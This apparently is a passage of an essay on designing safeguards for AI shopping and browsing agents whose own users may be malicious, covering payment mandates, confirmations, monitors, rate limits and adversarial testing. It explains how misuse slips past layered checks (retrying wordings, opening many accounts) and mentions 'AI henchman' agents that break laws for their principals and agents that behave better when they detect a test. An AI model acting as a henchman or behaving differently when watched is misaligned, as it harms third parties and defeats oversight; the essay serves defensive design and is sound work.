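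Face scans that confirm a purchase don't stop a cardholder who plans to misuse what he buys. If a man wants to hide a tracking device in his former partner's car, he can ask his agent to buy one and approve the purchase by looking into his phone. The scan confirms that he is entitled to spend the money, not what he plans to do with the device. To stop him, the model would have to refuse or the shop would have to question the order, and neither is likely for a product that most people use to track their luggage.

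A face scan may not show that the card belongs to the person using it. The phone compares the face with the one its owner enrolled, not with a picture of the cardholder. If a criminal added a stolen card to a wallet on their own phone, they could approve every purchase with their own face. Protection against this has to come from the bank's checks when someone adds a card and from fraud systems that detect unusual spending.

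The wallet does make it harder to cheat a shop. A customer might order a phone, receive it and then tell the bank that the agent bought it without permission, but the wallet's record of the approval makes that claim less believable. Card companies are preparing for disputes over agents. Fortune (2026) quotes a Visa executive on purchases in which the customer's intent and the shop's processing were both correct but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. Better data would help customers whose agents made mistakes as well as shops whose customers are lying.

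The check on every purchase may not last. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which users set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide when it needs approval, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. A cap of $200 a month limits what an honest user can lose to a mistake or a prompt injection, but a dishonest user can set the cap as high as the scheme requires. Users don't control Visa's fraud detection, so it can act against a dishonest cardholder as well as a thief.

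### Signed payment authorisations

ChatGPT Wallet works inside OpenAI's product, whereas Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a common standard for agents from different companies. The protocol centres on the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. A user might sign a mandate for a specific basket and price. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the mandate can set conditions in advance, such as running shoes for no more than $80.

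The signature works much like the one in Web Bot Auth, except that it shows what the user authorised rather than who operates the agent. Changing the price or the product after the user has signed invalidates the signature, so a shop or bank can detect that an agent has exceeded its instructions without knowing anything about the model or the person running it. This makes signed authorisations useful against agents that criminals run themselves. A criminal who has stolen a card number but not the owner's signing key can't produce a valid authorisation, even if the model does everything they ask.

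A dishonest cardholder can sign an authorisation as easily as approve a face scan. Signed authorisations also cover only payments, so they don't protect someone whose address an agent gives away for free.

How well mandates protect against thieves depends on what other ways to pay a shop accepts. If customers can also buy by typing a card number into a form, an agent run by a thief can enter a stolen number there without presenting a mandate. The shop can treat orders without a mandate with more suspicion and ask the bank to confirm them with the cardholder, but it can't refuse them all without losing the customers who still do their own shopping.

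## Designing an agent whose user may be the adversary

A provider can do little about an agent that a criminal runs independently. In its own app, the provider decides which safeguards apply to which actions, but it has to do so without knowing whether the user is honest. A manager who sends a staff list to her accountant and one who sends it to a stranger use the same app and type nearly the same words, so the same safeguards have to work for both.

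### Three questions about any safeguard

Three questions help to compare safeguards: who can answer the check, what information the answer is based on, and how much the check burdens each kind of user.

The manager answers the confirmation prompt herself, so it can't protect anyone from her. She doesn't control the agent's refusals, rate limits or a bank's fraud checks, although she may influence some of them by lying.

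An independent check can still fail if the person or program doing it has too little information. A supervisor who reads only "send staff list to accountant" will approve it. The model has the manager's instructions and the screen, and the provider has the manager's account history, but none of this shows why the employee moved house. The employee could explain, but nobody asks her. In deliberate misuse, the best-informed person the agent could ask is often the user, who wants the harm, so the designer has to rely on people and programs with less information.

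A good safeguard hinders a malicious user much more than an honest one. A limit of 50 messages a day doesn't affect someone who writes ten, but it takes away most of a fraudster's income. Watch mode makes both of them spend the same hour watching the agent. A ban on sending any file that contains addresses would hinder honest payroll clerks more than a malicious manager, who can email the file herself.

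### Which safeguard works against which harm

In the table, "works" means that a safeguard can stop a large share of the harm. "Helps a little" means that it stops a few cases or makes the harm slower or more expensive. The entries are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Who or what decides | Agent error | Prompt injection | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | User | Works | Works | Helps a little |
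| Takeover mode | User | Helps a little | Helps a little | Does nothing |
| Watch mode | User | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Intent check | User's own request | Works | Works | Helps a little |
| Second person's approval | Someone else | Works | Works | Works |
| Refusal | Model | Helps a little | Helps a little | Works |
| Misuse monitor | Provider | Does nothing | Helps a little | Works |
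| Rate limit | Provider | Helps a little | Helps a little | Works |
| Account enforcement | Provider | Does nothing | Does nothing | Works |
| Verified access | Provider | Does nothing | Does nothing | Works |
| Defences of websites and banks | Site or bank | Helps a little | Helps a little | Works |

Confirmation prompts help a little against deliberate misuse because they slow the user down and leave a record. Rate limits and account enforcement work against repeated misuse but do nothing about a single harmful email. Account enforcement also does nothing against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

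No safeguard that the user controls works against deliberate misuse. Approval by a second person works against errors, prompt injections and misuse, provided that person reads what they approve. Consumer products can rarely offer this, so most need one set of safeguards for errors and injections and another for misuse.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now separates the risks in a similar way. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) put an agent misled by a website in the same category as one that misunderstood its task. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 edition instead lists manipulation by third parties, failures of the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals separate from errors in execution, but the new list is more useful for choosing safeguards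 because each category covers a different source of risk.

### Sorting actions by who bears the harm

OpenAI's risk grades for Operator's tasks covered harm "to the user or others". A single grade shows how cautious the agent should be, but not whose approval matters. A $2,000 purchase and a post that damages a stranger's reputation might get the same grade, even though the user can accept the risk of the purchase but can't accept the risk of the post on the stranger's behalf.

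A designer can therefore sort actions by whom they could harm. If an action mainly risks the user's own money, files or time, a confirmation is enough. If it could seriously harm someone else, it needs an independent check as well as a confirmation, which can still catch mistakes such as a wrong recipient. A few actions are so dangerous, or so rarely useful to honest people, that the agent should refuse them for everyone or perform them only for people with verified access.

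Almost every action affects somebody else, so a designer sorting actions has to consider how likely and how serious the harm is. Anthropic uses a framework with five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy) and considers the likelihood and scale of misuse. A designer could also ask who would suffer each kind. With the staff list, only the employee is in physical danger. She also can't undo the harm, because the man will still know where she lives.

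Putting an independent check on every action would waste honest users' time. A check is worth its cost if

$$b \times s \times H > (1-b) \times C$$

where $b$ is the share of tasks that are malicious, $s$ is the share of those that the check stops, $H$ is the average harm of a malicious task and $C$ is the cost to each honest user. Suppose one task in 10,000 is malicious and the check stops 90% of those. If it takes honest users ten seconds, worth about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour, the average malicious task has to do more than about $620 of harm to justify the check. If the designer applies the check to only one task in 100, and that group still contains all the malicious tasks, the threshold falls to about $6.

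In practice, sorting will miss some malicious tasks, and a dollar figure is a poor measure of the employee's danger. But the calculation shows why a narrow check can be much stricter than a general one.

Choosing safeguards by who would be harmed can fail when the user has been deceived. A scammer on the telephone may persuade an elderly man to have his agent send his savings to a "safe" account. Only he would bear the loss, so under this rule the agent asks him to confirm, and he will approve because he believes the scammer. For large payments that are hard to reverse, a delay or a ban is safer than a confirmation, even when only the user's money is at risk.

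### Shoes, 500 messages and a home address

Buying shoes mainly risks the user's own money, so a confirmation that shows the size, price and delivery address is enough. The agent doesn't need to ask why the user wants shoes, and the provider doesn't need to search the account's history for signs of misuse. If a thief might be using the account, requiring a face scan leaves the decision to the owner.

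A request to message 500 strangers could come from a researcher who needs survey volunteers or from a fraudster. The recipients bear most of the harm, which ranges from brief annoyance to the loss of their savings. Banning bulk messages would be excessive, since most are harmless. The user should check the text first, because a mistake such as a wrong date would reach all 500 people. The model can then look for signs of fraud, such as a false claim to represent a bank.

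OpenAI's rules for Operator also prohibited users from misleading people about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent. The agent could therefore state in each message that an AI system sent it and on whose behalf. This would cause the researcher little trouble, but it would make it harder for a fraudster to pose as the recipient's nephew.

The agent could then send 50 messages and wait a day for complaints. The recipients know whether the message was welcome, which neither the model nor the provider can observe directly. Suppose 5% of recipients complain about a fraudulent message and 0.5% about an honest one, and the provider stops the mailing after two complaints. This rule would stop 72% of fraudulent mailings at this stage, and 2.6% of honest ones. Recipients would need an easy way to reach the provider, and the check would not protect the first 50. An organisation that often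 writes to large groups could verify its identity and get a higher limit.

Finding a private person's home address looks harmless because the agent only reads web pages, and a confirmation policy for actions that change something might never apply. Yet the harm can be severe. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives stalkers who research a target's whereabouts as an example of how criminals could use agents. Asking for the user's approval doesn't protect the target when the user is the stalker.

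OpenAI decided that ChatGPT agent should not do online research to "fetch or infer" personal data that people strongly expect to be private. Including "infer" matters because an agent might work out an address from a photograph of a street, a published running route and a school newsletter, even if no page contains the address.

Honest people look for addresses too, perhaps to invite an old friend to a wedding. The agent could decline the search but offer to pass on one message through a mutual acquaintance or a social network. The person being sought, who is best placed to judge, then decides whether to reply. This delays the wedding invitation by a few days, but a stalker gets no address unless the target chooses to give it. A lawyer who has to deliver court papers can't wait for the recipient's consent, so verified access is reasonable in that case.

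The manager's email falls between these examples, because companies send staff lists for good reasons. An agent with access to her mailbox could check whether the supposed accountant had ever written to the company before. If not, it could offer to remove the home addresses, or it could ask for the name of the accountant's firm and check the email address against the firm's website. This would delay an honest manager with a new accountant by a few minutes, while a dishonest one would have to prepare a better lie or send the file without the agent.

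### How layers combine

None of these checks is reliable alone, so providers use several. Suppose refusals stop 97% of harmful attempts, as in OpenAI's test of Operator, and a monitor stops 84% of the rest, which was the recall of ChatGPT agent's biology monitor on hard cases. The share that gets through is

$$0.03 \times 0.16 = 0.0048$$

or 0.48%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

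$$1 - (1 - 0.0048)^n$$

A user who makes 100 attempts has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 1.4%. To keep it that low over 100 attempts without closing the account, the monitor would have to catch about 99.5% of what the model failed to refuse. However, a user with 33 accounts gets 99 attempts, which brings the chance back to 38%.

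The two percentages come from different products and subjects, so 0.48% is not an estimate for any real agent. It is also probably too low, because layers tend to fail together. If the manager's story about the accountant gets past the model's refusals, it may also get past a monitor that reads the same conversation. If the monitor catches only half of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse, 1.5% of all attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success is then 4.4% in three attempts and 78% in 100.

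Layered safeguards are less likely to fail together if they use different information. A model reads the conversation, an account review compares many sessions, a recipient knows whether they asked for the message, and a rate limit applies whatever the user claims.

The calculation also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but a malicious user learns from each one. Suppose a provider tests 100 kinds of harmful task, and the model always refuses 97 of them and never refuses the other three. Its refusal rate is 97%, but a user who tries only those three will never be refused. A fraudster whose sixtieth wording works can use it a thousand more times.

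Weak spots in an agent's safeguards matter more when a user can replace one harmful task with another. A fraudster can switch to whichever scam the agent permits, while a stalker who wants one person's address can't switch so easily. For fraud, the provider should therefore pay more attention to the tasks its safeguards handle worst than to their average performance.

Every layer wrongly stops some honest tasks. If the model and the monitor each stop 1% of them, and their mistakes don't overlap, together they stop 2%. This is another reason to use only a single confirmation for buying shoes.

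### Whom should the agent serve?

In this design, the agent sometimes refuses its user's requests. One objection is that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for. O'Keefe and colleagues partly accept this. They call an agent loyal if it consistently follows its principal's instructions for the principal's benefit, and they distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI refuses to break the law for its principal, while an "AI henchman" breaks it whenever this serves the principal's goals.

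An AI henchman would avoid crimes that could expose its principal, like the drug smuggler in O'Keefe and colleagues' example who carefully obeys traffic laws because a speeding ticket could expose the drugs. Holding principals liable for their agents would therefore deter a henchman only from crimes that someone could easily trace. A human accomplice may also refuse out of conscience or betray the principal in return for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman would do neither.

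If the manager asked a human assistant to send the list to the man, the assistant might recognise his name and refuse, or warn the employee. An agent that always complies removes that obstacle. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on agency law, which developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. That assumption helped prevent principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others.

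O'Keefe and colleagues also recognise why users might prefer a henchman. From the principal's point of view, they write, each built-in legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". Many ordinary people might not mind an agent that breaks the law in small ways for them, so a provider that builds law-following agents could lose customers to one that doesn't. Partly for this reason, they want the law to require agents to be law-following, at least where the stakes are high.

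The law is also an incomplete guide to harm. Looking up an address in public records may be legal even when a stalker does it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI systems. In practice, therefore, a rule against finding private addresses has to come from the provider.

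Laws can also be unjust. In an authoritarian state, an agent that followed every law would refuse to help a dissident publish a banned article, and the police could use the provider's records to find out who had asked. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about state power, but mainly about governments that use AI henchmen. They cite other researchers' warning that advanced AI could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan" through greater surveillance and control. Their proposal focuses on settings such as government and core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

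A law-following agent restrains the state when government officials use it, but in a private citizen's browser it enforces whatever the state has made law. The argument for law-following agents is therefore stronger for officials than for consumers, whose agents need a shorter list of prohibitions based on serious harm to others. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI more cautiously, as a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

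Other critics fear control by companies. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a position paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. An advocate works for the user, whereas a platform's agent may also serve the company that runs it. A provider that can refuse tasks to protect strangers can also refuse them to protect its own sales, for example by making its agent reluctant to cancel a subscription. Users can object to such a refusal only if they know the rules.

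OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises its rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and care, which includes attention to the people the model's actions affect. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard limits take priority over the request, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

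Mowshowitz says this order of authority is fundamentally the same as in the previous edition. But the rules that nobody can override now put more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information, which should help the employee. The user can also now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects. That is sensible when the side effects fall on the user's own files, but protection for anyone else has to come from the rules that nobody can override.

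The current Model Spec also warns against paternalism. OpenAI says a model should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for instance, the model can say so, but the user decides. This principle is easier to apply if actions are sorted by who bears the harm. The man who quarrelled with his sister should be free to damage his own reputation if he insists, but he has no right to publicize her illness. Refusing to post about it isn't paternalism towards him, because the refusal protects her.

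*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the document in training, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules help honest users predict what a model will do, but they also make it easier for malicious users to look for gaps. A model that understands the reasons may recognise a harmful request that no rule covers, but its users then have to trust its judgement.

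The critics' concerns are a good reason to choose the least intrusive check that works. A model can refuse to find an address without anyone keeping a record of the request. Account enforcement needs records, so a provider should use it mainly for repeated or severe misuse. Refusing also leaves users free to act without the agent, whereas reporting every suspicious request would mean using the agent to inform on its users.

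### A simulated user who approves everything

A developer can test this design with a second model that plays a malicious user trying, for example, to get the staff list to the stranger. The simulated user approves every confirmation, completes every login, stays present whenever watch mode requires it, and lies about its purpose if the agent asks. The developer then measures how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that asks for confirmation five times and then sends the list fails the test.

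Testers need a setting where the agent can complete a harmful task without causing real damage. OpenAI told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause such damage, and they built mock websites, databases and emails for some of their tests. A developer could build a similar setting and check whether the list arrived in the stranger's mock inbox. The agent may notice that the setting is artificial and behave better than usual. The current Model Spec partly addresses this by telling models to treat side effects as real by default, even when a task looks like a test.

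OpenAI already uses adversarial simulated users to test how its models handle conversations about mental health. The simulated user reacts to each answer, so the conversation can go places a fixed script wouldn't. In these tests, 98.1% of GPT-5.5's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. For an agent, a score per message could be misleading. If failures were independent, about a third of conversations with 20 such messages would contain at least one failure. A test of misuse should therefore score the whole task, since one failure can be enough to send the list.

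The developer should run the same tasks with confirmations switched off. If 40 of 100 harmful tasks succeed without confirmations and 40 succeed with them, the confirmations didn't prevent any misuse. Adding the other safeguards one at a time shows what each contributes and whether they fail on the same tasks. Testing account enforcement takes longer because the simulator needs to make many attempts and open new accounts. It should also have a budget and be able to repeat what worked, as a real fraudster would.

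A small test can't establish that harm is rare. If none of 100 independent runs ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.48% would take more than 600 runs without harm. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. For an agent with that much power, even 600 runs without harm would be weak evidence.

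An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful tasks, so each one needs an honest counterpart. If the simulator asks the agent to send the staff list to the stranger in one run, an honest manager should ask it to send the list to a new accountant in another. The developer should report how often the list reaches the stranger and the accountant, and how long the manager has to wait.
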